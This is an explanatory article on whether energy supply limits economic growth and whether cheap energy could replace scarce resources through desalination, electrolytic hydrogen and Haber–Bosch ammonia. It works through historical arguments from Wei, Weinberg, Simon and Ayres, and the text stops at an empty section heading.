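# Energy as a limit on economic growth, and whether desalination, electrolytic hydrogen and other substitutes can remove it

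## What it means for energy to limit growth

Everything that people produce takes some energy. Economists, physicists and engineers have long disagreed about whether the supply of energy therefore limits economic growth, the rise in the total value of output from year to year. Much of the debate concerns substitution. With enough cheap energy, a dry country can take fresh water from the sea, and a country without natural gas can make hydrogen from water and combine it with nitrogen from the air to make fertiliser. The scarcity of many different resources would then depend on the scarcity of energy.

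Some people who reason this way are optimists who expect technology to make energy cheap and other shortages to disappear. Their line of argument goes back to the decades after the Second World War. Ecological economists, who study the economy as a physical process on a finite planet, doubt that anyone can count on this. So do net-energy analysts, who subtract the energy used to obtain each source from the energy it supplies. Most mainstream economists think energy matters less to growth than either the optimists or the doubters do, because spending on it is usually less than a tenth of total output and buyers find ways to use less when its price rises.

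The dispute has become topical since the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage for much of the Persian Gulf's oil and gas, closed to traffic in late February 2026. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, calls the result the "largest energy shock in history" (Evans 2026, *IEA*).

### Energy, power and the size of the system

A joule is a unit of energy, and lifting an apple by a metre takes about one. Power is the rate at which energy flows, and one watt is one joule per second. A 2-kilowatt kettle uses a kilowatt-hour, the unit on household electricity bills, in half an hour. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules. An adult's body uses energy from food at a rate of roughly 100 watts.

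News about power stations often confuses energy with power. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) counts 605 gigawatts of new solar panels in 2025, which is the power they would produce in full sun. Annual solar output rose by 600 terawatt-hours, an average of about 68 gigawatts over the year. Night, cloud and low sun account for most of the difference.

The exajoule (a billion billion joules, or 278 terawatt-hours) and the terawatt (a thousand gigawatts) are convenient units for the whole world. The IEA review puts total energy supply in 2025 at 655 exajoules, an average flow of almost 21 terawatts. For 8.2 billion people, that is about 2.5 kilowatts each, or 25 times what the human body uses.

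Other counts differ somewhat, but a difference of a tenth does not affect any argument about limits to growth. *Useful energy demand (IEA)* (van der Leun, 2026) quotes an IEA commentary from December 2026 that gives 670 exajoules for the same year. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), part of a series that this professional body took over from the oil company BP, gives a little over 600. It covers only commercially traded fuels, according to Our World in Data's *Energy mix* (2026), so it misses much of the wood and dung that households gather for themselves, which probably explains a good part of the gap.

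All these totals are for primary energy, meaning energy as found in nature, before conversion losses. A coal plant turns about a third of the energy in its coal into electricity, and a gas plant about half (Ritchie and Rosado, 2026, *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts*). Solar panels and wind turbines burn no fuel, so statisticians have to choose how to count their output. The Energy Institute used to multiply it by about 2.5 to show how much fuel they saved. It now counts 100 terawatt-hours of solar electricity as 100, but the same amount of nuclear electricity as about 300, because it counts the reactor's heat.

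The convention matters when these statistics are used to argue about growth. A country that replaces coal power with solar power cuts the primary energy behind each kilowatt-hour by two-thirds without reducing the electricity supplied. Clean sources also do not need to supply as much energy as today's primary total. Evans and Nam (2026), in *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*, call the assumption that they must the "primary energy fallacy" and illustrate it with transport, where 105 units of energy produce 20 units of movement.

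The table shows energy at each stage of the system in 2025. The primary, final and useful energy figures are the ones van der Leun quotes. The electricity figure is converted from the 28,600 terawatt-hours of consumption given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026).

| Stage | Exajoules in 2025 | Average flow (terawatts) | Per person (kilowatts) |
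|---|---|---|---|
| Primary energy | 670 | 21.2 | 2.6 |
| Final energy, delivered to users | 470 | 14.9 | 1.8 |
| Electricity, as part of final energy | 103 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| Useful energy (heat, motion, cooling, light) | 275 | 8.7 | 1.1 |

Electricity is therefore only about 22% of the energy users receive. The figure in the useful row is the least certain of the four because no meter records useful energy, so the IEA estimates it from a model of more than 200 kinds of equipment. It also includes some energy that people would call wasted. Van der Leun points out that all the electricity that moves a heavy electric car counts as useful, although an electric bicycle could make the same trip on a fraction of it.

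### The least energy a task can take

Raising a cubic metre of water by 100 metres takes at least 0.27 kilowatt-hours, because the water gains that much energy. Real pumps need more because of friction. Chemical tasks such as taking salt out of seawater or splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen also have a thermodynamic minimum, which is the least energy that physics allows for a given transformation, however good the technology.

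The U.S. Department of Energy's *Seawater desalination bandwidth study 2017* (2017) compares the thermodynamic minimum with three higher levels of energy use. "Current typical" is what American plants used in 2016. "State of the art" is what they would use with the best existing technology in the world, and "practical minimum" is what they might use if technologies under development came into service. No commercial plant can reach the thermodynamic minimum.

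Modern seawater plants use 3 to 4.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre of fresh water, according to Lienhard (2018), while the theoretical minimum is roughly 1. The difference is the most that engineers could still save. Better technology might halve desalination's energy use, but it cannot eliminate it.

A thermodynamic minimum applies to one defined transformation, such as desalinating a cubic metre of water. Nobody can calculate one for a dollar of economic output, because output is a sum of money values and people can change what they buy.

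### What makes a constraint bind

An aluminium smelter needs roughly 14 megawatt-hours of electricity and 2 tonnes of alumina (refined ore) for each tonne of metal, and has little room to vary the proportion. Suppose that it has 1,400 megawatt-hours and 300 tonnes of alumina. The electricity is enough for 100 tonnes of metal and the alumina for 150, so the smelter makes 100:

output = the smaller of (1,400 ÷ 14) and (300 ÷ 2) = the smaller of 100 and 150 = 100 tonnes.

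Another 14 megawatt-hours of electricity would let the smelter produce one more tonne of aluminium, but more alumina would not increase output. Electricity is therefore the binding constraint, the input whose shortage currently limits output. With 2,100 megawatt-hours, the smelter would have just enough electricity to use all its alumina. Beyond that point, alumina would be the binding constraint, and extra electricity would not increase output.

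The smelter can't make anything without both electricity and alumina, but only electricity limits its output. Showing that an economy cannot run without energy therefore doesn't show that energy is what holds it back. Prices are evidence of which input is limiting, because the smelter's owner would pay a great deal for more electricity and nothing for more alumina.

Fixed proportions are an extreme case. Most users can replace some energy with insulation, better motors or a different product. The more easily they can do so, the less harm a shortage does. Economists measure this ease as the elasticity of substitution.

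Work on poor countries often uses the phrase "binding constraint". Rodrik's *Diagnostics Before Prescription* advises governments to find the most serious constraint before they prescribe a remedy, because not all constraints bind equally. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) turns that search into a decision tree and discusses the evidence needed at each branch. The method works country by country, and energy should be assessed the same way, because the same shock can affect some countries much more than others. The Hormuz crisis temporarily removed nearly 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas. The largest economies coped, partly by switching from gas to coal, and the IEA still forecast that world electricity demand would grow by 3.6% in 2026, faster than the year before. Bangladesh and Pakistan, which depend on imported gas and could less easily afford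 the higher price, had to cut their electricity use.

### Three claims about energy and growth

"Energy limits growth" can mean that the world cannot currently build new supply fast enough. It can also mean that output depends so heavily on energy that a shortage, or a decline in the quality of energy sources, will stop growth. Or it can mean that physics caps the total amount of energy that people can ever use on Earth. A person can consistently accept any one of these claims and reject the others, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

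**Supply is too slow to build.** In *The Kilowatt Economy*, Eldridge (2026) makes this claim about electricity, which he says is becoming "the binding constraint on economic growth globally", ahead of chips, capital or ideas. He cites forecasts that demand will grow by nearly 4% a year for a decade, a rate that would require doubling the world's electricity system in about twenty years. He also cites forecasts that annual spending on grids must rise from $400 billion to about $600 billion by 2030. Eldridge runs a company that develops energy infrastructure in Brazil, so he has a commercial interest in the claim.

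A forecast of fast growth in electricity consumption does not show that energy limits economic growth, because electricity must be generated to be consumed, so the forecast also assumes fast growth in supply. Evidence of unmet demand would support the claim, such as finished factories and data centres without a connection, long waits for transformers, or prices far above the cost of generation.

The world added 800 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2025, the most ever, according to the IEA. But in the Energy Institute's review, the consultancy Kearney warns that grids, storage and flexibility are not keeping pace with generation. That may not be true of storage, since battery installations rose by 40% in 2025 and solar installations by 12%, though batteries started from a much lower base. It seems more likely to be true of grids.

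A shortage may also affect one industry much more than the world as a whole. Evans and Nam report that data centres used 2% of the world's electricity in 2025, yet they made up about half of the growth in American electricity demand, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*. In any case, a limit on the speed of construction only delays growth, by years or decades, until construction catches up.

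**Output depends on energy too heavily to grow without it.** Here the concern is with what a source delivers after paying its own way. Weisz (2004), in *Basic Choices and Constraints on Long-Term Energy Supplies*, writes the net energy from a source, per year, as

net energy = production − (energy for operation + *E* ÷ *T*),

where *E* is the energy that went into building the plant and *T* is its lifetime in years. Take a plant that produces 100 units a year, uses 10 in operation, took 200 to build and lasts 20 years. It delivers 100 − (10 + 10) = 80. Now let the resource get worse, so that operation takes 40 and construction 800. Net energy falls to 100 − (40 + 40) = 20, and society needs four such plants to get what one used to provide. Gross production statistics would show a boom.

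Weisz's own example is encouraging. The solar cells of 1972 would have had to work for at least 20 years to replace the energy used to make them, but by 1999 this had fallen to 3 to 7 years. Weisz follows the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who complained in the 1970s that his colleagues wrote as if the economy could grow without a continuous supply of new energy.

The formula is simple accounting and hard to dispute. Forecasts of when energy will limit growth have been less reliable. Weisz saw a shortage of natural gas in the United States in 2004 and thought the country's proven reserves would last very few years. But American exports of liquefied natural gas grew by 27% in 2025, according to the Energy Institute.

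Evidence on this claim has to come from trends in net energy and from what happens to output when energy becomes scarce or expensive. The long-run record of energy use and output is also relevant. According to the Energy Institute, the world economy grew 14-fold over 75 years while energy demand grew sixfold, so a unit of output now takes less than half as much energy as it did at the start. The IEA found that output grew by 3.1% in 2025 and energy demand by 1.3%. These figures are evidence against a fixed ratio between energy use and output, but they do not show that output can grow while energy use falls, because energy use rose greatly over the 75 years.

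**Physics caps total energy use.** A sixfold rise in energy use over 75 years is about 2.4% a year. At that rate, energy use grows tenfold in a little under a century and about a thousandfold in three. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth must radiate to space, so this growth cannot continue indefinitely on one planet. The evidence for such a ceiling comes from the planet's heat balance, not economic statistics, and the arithmetic of compound growth shows how far off it is. A cap on energy would cap output only if people also stopped finding ways to get more value from each joule, which is a question for economics.

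### Sources, uses and carriers

An energy source adds to the energy people have available. Weisz divides natural sources into stocks, such as fossil fuels and uranium, which are finite in amount, and the flow of sunlight (including wind and plant matter), which is finite in rate. Tides add little to these. Everything else in the energy system moves energy, changes its form or uses it up.

Desalination adds to the demand for energy. A typical American draws about 0.37 cubic metres of water a day from the public supply. By Lienhard's figures, producing that much from seawater would take between 1.1 and 1.7 kilowatt-hours of electricity, while the average person in the world uses a little under 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day for all purposes. Many countries can afford the extra electricity.

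People more easily mistake hydrogen for a source of energy, because it burns. Electrolytic hydrogen is made by splitting water with electricity, and it only carries the energy used to make it. Burning it turns it back into water, so even a perfect electrolyser would only break even, and real ones lose energy at every step. Converting coal into motor fuel also loses energy. By Weisz's figures, it takes two units of energy in coal to make one in fuel.

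Desalination and electrolysis can't determine whether energy limits growth, because they turn shortages of water and hydrogen into demand for electricity. This is often very worthwhile, since electricity can come from many sources, unlike a river. But the more shortages a country removes this way, the more it depends on getting electricity cheaply.

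## The argument that cheap energy can replace other scarce resources

Some engineers and economists think that cheap energy could relieve nearly every shortage of materials, not only those of water and hydrogen, which would leave energy as the only resource that ultimately matters. James Wei, a chemical engineer who had made his career at the oil company Mobil, set out an unusually clear version of this argument in *Energy* (Wei 1972). He called energy "the ultimate raw material".

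### Every shortage has a price in energy

Wei starts from the fact that matter does not disappear when people use it. Apart from hydrogen, the chemical elements hardly ever leave the Earth. The copper in a discarded phone still exists, but it is mixed with other waste in a landfill. With enough energy, people can separate any material, concentrate it and recombine it chemically. The economist Bruno Fritsch made the same point to the World Energy Council in 1995. He argued in *Energy* that a "depleted" resource is one that people cannot get in the right concentration at the right place and time, and that energy can fix this for practically every element. If so, enough energy can end any shortage, and a shortage matters only as much as energy is expensive.

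The argument covers materials and not energy itself. As with hydrogen, remaking petrol from its exhaust takes more energy than burning it released.

Physics sets a surprisingly low minimum for gathering dispersed matter. For an ideal mixture, the least work needed to extract a little of one substance is

minimum energy per mole = *R* × *T* × ln(1 ÷ *x*),

where *R* is the gas constant (8.3 joules per mole per degree), *T* is the absolute temperature and *x* is the substance's share of the molecules. Because of the logarithm, diluting copper a thousandfold adds only about 17 kilojoules per mole at room temperature, or 0.27 gigajoules per tonne. Real mines do far worse. Their energy use rises roughly in line with the rock they have to dig and crush, and a thousandfold dilution means a thousand times as much rock. So "given enough energy" can mean a modest amount or an absurd one, depending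 on how dilute the material is and whether anyone has a good process for collecting it.

### When cheap energy makes a substitute cheap

Energy is also only part of what a substitute costs:

cost of the substitute = (energy per unit × price of energy) + capital and other costs per unit.

Suppose that a tonne of ammonia takes 10 megawatt-hours of electricity, which is realistic when the hydrogen comes from electrolysis, and that everything else costs $10. With electricity at $2 per megawatt-hour, the ammonia costs 10 × $2 + $10 = $30. Halving the electricity price saves $10, halving it again saves $5, and even free electricity would leave a cost of $10.

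Cheap energy therefore helps most where energy makes up most of the cost, and further price cuts help less as energy gets cheaper. By Wei's figures, energy made up 3.5% of the cost of the average American industrial product around 1970, with shares ranging from 8% for chemicals to 0.3% for clothing. Free energy would have saved a clothing factory almost nothing directly, though it would have made the factory's cloth and machines somewhat cheaper.

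The capital cost per unit of output depends on how many hours a plant runs. If its owner runs it only when electricity is cheap, say a third of the time, that cost is three times what it would be if the plant ran all the time. Very cheap but intermittent power may therefore be worth less to a factory than more expensive power that it can use all year.

Engineers can also trade energy costs against capital costs. An electrolyser that carries more current through each square metre produces more hydrogen from the same equipment but wastes more electricity. This is worthwhile when electricity is cheap, so a fall in the energy price can also lower the capital cost per unit of hydrogen.

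A substitute that people can produce in quantity limits the price of the resource it replaces. Wei expected oil made from coal, shale and tar sand to cap the price of crude oil at $4 to $6 a barrel for many years. Less than two years later, oil cost more than $11, and no surge in synthetic oil production followed. Such an industry takes years to build, and cost estimates for plants that nobody has yet built at full size tend to be too low.

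### Weinberg's food factories

The most ambitious plan to put the argument into practice came from the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Weinberg coined the term "technological fix" (Johnston, 2018, *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*) and thought engineering could sometimes solve social problems better than social measures could. He applied this idea to hunger in *The Coming Age of Nuclear Energy*, a 1967 lecture to the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna.

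Plant breeders had just developed short-stemmed wheats that could yield 100 bushels an acre, but only with plenty of water and nitrogen fertiliser. Weinberg proposed to supply both with nuclear reactors on desert coasts. Heat from the reactors would distil seawater, and their electricity would split water to produce hydrogen for making ammonia. He wanted eventually to use advanced breeder reactors, which make more nuclear fuel than they consume, and expected them to provide cheap power "essentially forever".

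Weinberg took the farming arithmetic from his colleague Philip Hammond. A wheat crop needs 20 inches of water, or about 540,000 gallons an acre. A good yield of 75 bushels is about 2 tonnes of grain, enough calories to feed one person for some 2,700 days. Growing one person's food therefore takes about 200 gallons of water a day. At 15 cents per 1,000 gallons, that water would cost 3 cents a day, which Weinberg thought just about tolerable for a poor country.

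The argument then depended on the prices. The table shows his main figures, with electricity in mills (tenths of a cent). The last column adjusts for inflation using the US consumer price index, which rose about 9.6-fold between 1967 and 2025.

| Weinberg's figure | 1967 dollars | 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity from advanced breeders | 1 to 1.5 mills per kilowatt-hour | 1.0 to 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour |
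| Desalinated water | 10 to 15 cents per 1,000 gallons | 25 to 38 cents per cubic metre |
| Ammonia, with electricity at 2 mills | about $30 per ton | about $290 per ton |
| First complex, using existing reactor types | $900 million | $8.7 billion |

Ammonia was a simpler case than water, since electricity would have made up about two-thirds of its cost, as in the example above. In *Redeployment of the National Laboratories*, a commentary published that July, Weinberg calculated that the thermodynamic minimum energy for desalination, 3 kilowatt-hours per 1,000 gallons, would cost about half a cent with a cheap breeder reactor. That left about 9 cents of the 10-cent target for the plant and for all the energy a real process uses beyond the minimum. The evaporators of the day used more than 30 times as much heat as an ideal process.

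Weinberg relied on the nuclear economist J. A. Lane for the electricity target. Lane supposed that reactors would grow to 5,000 or even 10,000 megawatts each, and that their size would reduce construction costs to between $40 and $55 per kilowatt. With annual capital charges of 12% and a capacity factor of 80%, a kilowatt of capacity built for $40 costs $4.80 a year and produces about 7,000 kilowatt-hours, or 0.7 mills per kilowatt-hour. At $55, the capital cost is almost 1 mill. Fuel added 0.1 to 0.2 mills and operation another 0.2, for a total of 1.0 to 1.4 mills. American utilities were then paying about $135 per kilowatt for much smaller reactors, and the Tennessee Valley Authority expected power from its newest order to cost 2.75 mills.

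In the summer of 1967, an Oak Ridge team designed a first complex that did not need breeder reactors. A 2,000-megawatt reactor would supply a plant desalinating 500 million gallons a day, enough to irrigate 140,000 acres with about 48 inches of water a year. The team calculated that the complex would sell $330 million of products a year and earn $136 million in profit, or 15% of the investment. Crops accounted for only $100 million of the "food factory's" projected sales, and the rest came from ammonia, phosphorus, chlorine and other industrial products.

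The plans soon grew. In the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Agro-Industrial Parks*, Will Davis describes a 1968 version with a billion gallons of water a day and 300,000 acres of crops, which would have fed 6 million people. Its designers had the Middle East, India and Puerto Rico in mind.

### What went wrong

Nobody built any of these complexes, or even the Los Angeles plant that Weinberg had cited as the state of desalination technology at the time. That plant was supposed to produce 150 million gallons of water a day at 22 cents per 1,000 gallons.

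Weinberg's own explanation was cost. In *Toward an Acceptable Nuclear Future*, a talk given in Salzburg ten years after the Vienna lecture, Weinberg (1977) admitted that he often wished he could "unsay" what he had said in Vienna. In 1967, utilities could contract for a reactor at a little over $100 per kilowatt, and the complexes had "seemed like legitimate extrapolations". By 1977 he was assuming $1,500 per kilowatt. With Lane's capital charges and running hours, that comes to about 26 mills per kilowatt-hour before fuel, or 14 mills in 1967 money, so the electricity for a $30 ton of ammonia would have cost about $140.

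The breeder was also in trouble. The United States had turned against reprocessing spent fuel and against its demonstration breeder at Clinch River, largely for fear that plutonium would spread nuclear weapons. Licensing had become contentious because the public no longer agreed that nuclear power was desirable.

Weinberg withdrew the price forecast but kept the argument about substitution. He still believed that humanity's fate would eventually depend on the energy available to it, and he still hoped for cheap power from thorium or molten-salt reactors. He was much more critical of solar power. A society that ran on it alone would need to store enough electricity for at least six cloudy days, at about $40 per kilowatt-hour of storage, and he concluded that its electricity might cost four to six times as much as nuclear electricity. He added that untried energy systems usually cost more in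 practice than in theory, as he had just learned from his own reactors.

The episode is much better evidence about forecasts of cheap energy than against the chemistry of the food factories, which nobody tried at this scale. The formula treats the price of energy as given, but that price is itself mostly capital cost when the fuel is uranium or sunlight, and in 1967 it was the number Weinberg knew least about.

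### From mercury to everything

A lecture given in Eindhoven in September 1975, *Age of substitutability* (1975), subtitled "or what do we do when the mercury runs out", set out the general thesis behind the complexes. *Science* published it the next year, and the *American Economic Review* reprinted it as *The Age of Substitutability* (Goeller and Weinberg, 1978). H. E. Goeller, who worked at Oak Ridge with Weinberg, went through the uses of mercury with him. They showed that other materials or techniques could replace it, and argued that the same was true of all but a few scarce materials, such as phosphorus.

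Wei's form of substitution was to recover the same element from wherever it had ended up, however thinly spread, while Goeller and Weinberg mostly accepted a more common material that could do the same job. Using a more common material usually takes far less energy, but someone has to find one that works.

The idea's best-known name comes from the economist Julian Simon, who called energy "the master resource" because people can use it to convert one material into another. MasterResource, a free-market blog named after the phrase, traces it to page 91 of his book *The Ultimate Resource* (1981). Simon repeated the claim in *When Will We Run Out of Oil?*, a chapter of the 1996 edition, where he answered the question with "Never!" By "the ultimate resource" he meant people, whose ingenuity he expected to keep finding more energy.

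In Practical Ethics' *Water, food or energy* (2011), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, estimated the cost of desalinating all the water the world used, growing all its crops without soil in greenhouses, and getting almost all its energy from the sun. Water would cost about $2 trillion a year and food between $0.6 trillion and $5.4 trillion. Solar panels would cost $141 trillion to install, or about $7 trillion a year with replacements. The world was already spending $3.6 trillion on agriculture and $6.3 trillion on energy, so he concluded that it would not run short of basic resources.

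Armstrong's estimate of the cost of energy was much too low for 2011. He priced 15 terawatts of supply at $7 per watt, which is actually $105 trillion, but that was the price per watt of output in full sun, and panels average about a sixth of that output over a year. The panels would have cost over $600 trillion, ten times the annual output of the world economy. He also left out storage, which was the reason Weinberg had despaired of solar power, on the grounds that existing energy sources have hidden costs too. His conclusion is more plausible today because large solar farms now cost less than a dollar per watt. At that price, the panels would cost about $90 trillion, still without storage.

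Water has the opposite problem. In the comments, Armstrong estimated that desalinating all 4,500 cubic kilometres would take 1 terawatt, using the lowest figure he could find, 2 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre. At Lienhard's 3 to 4.5 kilowatt-hours, it would take 1.5 to 2.3 terawatts, or half to two-thirds of the electricity the world now uses. A reader also pointed out that the water would have to be pumped inland. But farms used about 70% of the water, and farmers would use much less if they had to pay for desalinated water.

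### How much energy would people want?

In *Energy Superabundance*, Vernon and Dourado ask what people would do with far more energy than they have now. They define superabundance as 40 kilowatts per person, about twice Iceland's consumption per person and 17 times the world average in 2019. Much of that energy would replace time and land. Supersonic aircraft burn more fuel to shorten flights, and indoor farms use electric light to grow crops on less land. A rocket from Los Angeles to Sydney would arrive in about an hour but use perhaps 40,000 megawatt-hours, compared with 2,000 for a Boeing 747.

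Their figures also show how far the price of energy would have to fall. They quote a review of many studies that puts the long-run price elasticity of energy demand at −0.572, meaning that a 1% fall in price raises consumption by about 0.57%. They calculate that if this elasticity held at every price, doubling consumption would require a price cut of 70%. By the same method, a 17-fold increase would require a cut of more than 99%. They warn against taking the estimate so literally, and richer people would buy more energy at any given price. Even so, the estimate suggests that most of the extra energy would go to uses that people value very little today.

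Weinberg, by contrast, had expected industrial demand to be very elastic, because whole branches of heavy chemistry would switch to electricity somewhere between 3 mills and 1 mill. An average based on past prices can't rule this out, since nobody has yet offered industry power that cheap on a large scale. But the average does mean that the case for a new industrial revolution depends on processes that become worthwhile only below today's prices, and these have to be judged one at a time.

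Recent versions of the argument add artificial intelligence. In *Infinite Intelligence Solves Most Problems*, the writer Tomas Pueyo begins much as Wei did, by claiming that everything people buy comes from land, raw materials, energy and human work. Free energy would remove the scarcity of raw materials, if necessary by turning one element into another, and vertical farms would do the same for farmland. He thinks human work is really intelligence, and so is the knowledge needed to make energy cheap. That leaves intelligence as the only basic scarcity, and he expects AI to end it. This is close to Simon's view, with machines in place of people. Pueyo also leaves out the second half of the cost formula. A reactor or accelerator that transmutes elements would still be an expensive machine even if its electricity were free.

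In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, named intelligence and energy as the two long-standing limits on progress and predicted that both would become abundant in the 2030s. He expected the cost of intelligence to fall towards the cost of electricity as the production of data centres becomes automated. Automation could also reduce the cost of equipment for replacing other scarce resources, while cheap energy would reduce the cost of running it. If robots could build desalination plants and solar farms with little human labour, many substitutes that are now too expensive because of their equipment would become affordable. The argument therefore depends on two separate forecasts, that energy will become cheap and that robots will be able to do this work.

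### Where substitution stops

Robert Ayres, a physicist who worked on the economics of resources, accepted more of the argument than most of its critics. In *On the Practical Limits to Substitution*, Ayres (2005) rejects the claim by some ecological economists that the second law of thermodynamics ties civilisation to a finite stock of rich ores and fuels. He writes that the second law does not rule out recycling scarce metals indefinitely, given a large enough flow of usable energy, but he questions whether the flow would be large enough.

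Ayres's most dramatic example is lead. Miners dig ore that is at least 2% lead, and producing a tonne of metal from it takes barely 10 gigajoules. Ordinary rock contains about 20 parts per million, a thousand times less. A mill can crush ore and sort out the grains of lead mineral, but in ordinary rock single atoms of lead sit inside the crystals of other minerals, so a refinery would have to break down all the rock chemically. He estimates that this would take about 400,000 gigajoules per tonne of lead, 40,000 times as much as now. For copper, he expects an increase of hundreds or thousands of times.

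At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, the low end of Weinberg's target in today's money, the energy for that tonne of lead would cost $1.1 million, while lead sells for about $2,000 a tonne. Replacing the roughly 4.5 million tonnes that the world mines each year would take 1,800 exajoules, nearly three times the world's annual supply of primary energy. The thermodynamic minimum is only around 1 gigajoule per tonne, so thermodynamics allows a more efficient process, but nobody has developed one.

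The usual reply is that miners have never had to use ore nearly as poor as ordinary rock. Schwerhoff and Stuermer collected data on 65 non-renewable resources from 1700 to 2018 and found that most of their prices had not risen, although production had grown enormously. They attribute this to better technology, which makes it possible to mine poorer deposits that hold larger quantities. Ayres doubts that the pattern will continue. He suspects that scarce metals occur in two separate groups, with a small amount in ores, nearly all the rest in common rock, and little in between. He concedes that most geologists regard this as speculation. The price data can't settle the matter because they cover only ores already mined. They do give reason to be suspicious of predictions of imminent exhaustion, including those of Ayres, who expected world oil production to peak near or soon after 2010, when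 in fact it kept rising.

Goeller and Weinberg's kind of substitution offers a better reply, since people rarely need a particular element. Most lead goes into vehicle batteries, and lithium batteries can do that job. Copper is harder to replace. Aluminium, the only serious alternative for motor windings, conducts 60% as well, so Ayres expects heavier, hotter and less efficient motors. That would be a real loss, but the motors would still work. Aluminium is also one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust, so its producers mainly need electricity.

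Ayres was mistaken about carbon. He wrote that he had found no industrial process for turning carbon dioxide into hydrocarbons, and concluded that only plants could supply the carbon for plastics and synthetic fibres once fossil fuels were gone. But chemists have known since the early twentieth century how to make methane, a hydrocarbon, from carbon dioxide and hydrogen. Vernon and Dourado expect cheap electricity to be used to turn carbon dioxide from the air into jet fuel. These conversions take a lot of energy, but cheap energy would remove that obstacle.

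His doubts about living systems are more serious, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich shared them. In *The Limits to Substitution*, Ehrlich (1989) called Goeller and Weinberg's thesis an extreme version of a fallacy, though he noted that they had applied it only to minerals, the relatively simple case. Pollination, fertile soil and a stable climate are not materials that people can concentrate or replace with aluminium.

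Ayres's calculation for lead shows that cheap energy cannot make it possible to recover every element affordably from any source. However, the calculation depends on a raw material that becomes more dilute as the best deposits run out, which is not true of air or seawater. Nitrogen makes up 78% of the air everywhere, and a country that takes it for fertiliser does not reduce its neighbours' supply.

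## Nitrogen fertiliser from air: the Haber–Bosch process

Nitrogen fertiliser is the best precedent for replacing a scarce resource with energy, because the whole world has already made the switch. Around 1900, farmers got nitrogen for their crops from manure, legumes and a few natural deposits. Factories now take about 160 million tonnes of nitrogen from the air each year, according to the U.S. Geological Survey summary *Nitrogen (Fixed)—Ammonia* (Brioche, 2026). Nearly all these factories use the Haber–Bosch process, which combines nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia.

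### The shortage around 1900

Plants need nitrogen to make protein. Air is mostly nitrogen, but its atoms come in tightly bound pairs that plants can't use. Plants need fixed nitrogen, which is nitrogen in a compound such as ammonia or nitrate. In nature, bacteria do most of the fixing, especially those in the roots of clover, beans and other legumes.

In his 1898 *Address of the President before the British Association*, the chemist William Crookes warned that fixed nitrogen was running out. He counted 516 million people who lived on wheat bread, and their number was growing by more than 6 million a year. He thought farmers could find at most another 100 million acres of wheat land, enough to feed the extra people until 1931. After that, farmers would need higher yields, and therefore more nitrogen.

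Crookes went through the possible sources of nitrogen. Guano, the droppings of seabirds, was nearly gone. Europe's gasworks recovered no more than 400,000 tons of ammonium sulphate a year from coal. Clover stopped growing well on land where farmers planted it too often. British towns flushed £16 million worth of nitrogen into the sea each year, and nobody had a good way to recover it. That left sodium nitrate from a desert in northern Chile, which exported about 1.2 million tons of it a year.

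A field at Rothamsted, an English research farm, averaged 11.9 bushels of wheat an acre over 13 years without manure, and 36.4 over the next 13 years with sodium nitrate and other minerals. From this, Crookes calculated that raising the world's average yield from 12.7 to 20 bushels would take 12 million more tons of nitrate a year. Even on a generous estimate, Chile's deposits would last no more than four years at that rate.

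Crookes proposed burning the nitrogen in air with an electric arc. A laboratory experiment by Lord Rayleigh implied that a ton of nitrate would take 14,000 kilowatt-hours. Crookes put the cost per ton at £26 with electricity from steam engines but only £5 with hydropower from Niagara Falls, while Chilean nitrate cost £7 10s. His plan therefore depended on cheap energy. He was wrong to think that Niagara alone could power the production of all 12 million tons a year. That would take an average of 19 gigawatts, and the river's entire fall between Lake Erie and Lake Ontario could supply less than 6.

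By 1931 there was a glut of wheat rather than the predicted famine, mainly because farmers had ploughed up so much new land. The world came to depend heavily on synthetic nitrogen only after 1950.

### Why the reaction needs heat, pressure and a catalyst

The central reaction of the Haber–Bosch process is

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃.

The reaction of nitrogen with hydrogen to form ammonia gives off 92 kilojoules of heat for each mole of nitrogen, so in principle it needs no energy once the hydrogen is available. But breaking the bond between the two nitrogen atoms takes 945 kilojoules per mole, and at room temperature almost no ammonia forms. Heating speeds up the reaction but also favours the reverse reaction, in which ammonia breaks back down into nitrogen and hydrogen.

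Pressure counteracts this. At equilibrium, the pressures of the three gases satisfy

(pressure of NH₃)² ÷ (pressure of N₂ × (pressure of H₂)³) = *K*,

where *K* depends only on temperature (at high pressure this is an approximation) and falls as the gas gets hotter. Doubling all three pressures multiplies the top by 4 and the bottom by 16, so more ammonia must form before the two sides balance again. The table gives the share of ammonia at equilibrium when the plant starts with three parts of hydrogen to one of nitrogen.

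| Temperature | 10 atmospheres | 100 atmospheres | 300 atmospheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 °C | 51% | 82% | 90% |
| 300 °C | 15% | 52% | 71% |
| 400 °C | 4% | 25% | 47% |
| 500 °C | 1% | 11% | 26% |
| 600 °C | 0.5% | 5% | 14% |

A catalyst speeds up the reaction but does not change any number in this table. It lets a plant work at the temperatures in the middle rows instead of much higher ones, where almost no ammonia would survive. Modern plants use iron catalysts at 350 to 500 °C and 100 to 300 atmospheres (Rouwenhorst, Jardali and colleagues, 2021, *From the Birkeland–Eyde process towards energy-efficient plasma-based NOX synthesis*). Only 15 to 20% of the gas turns into ammonia on each pass, so the plant cools the mixture until the ammonia condenses, then recycles the rest.

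Most of the equipment and nearly all the energy go into making the hydrogen. A plant that runs on natural gas first reacts methane with steam at 850 to 900 °C, which produces carbon monoxide and hydrogen. It then burns the leftover methane with some air, which also supplies the nitrogen. More steam turns the carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide and more hydrogen, and the plant removes the carbon dioxide before it compresses the gas. About two-thirds of the methane ends up as hydrogen, and the rest provides heat. Coal can replace the natural gas, but this takes more energy.

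### From the laboratory to the factory

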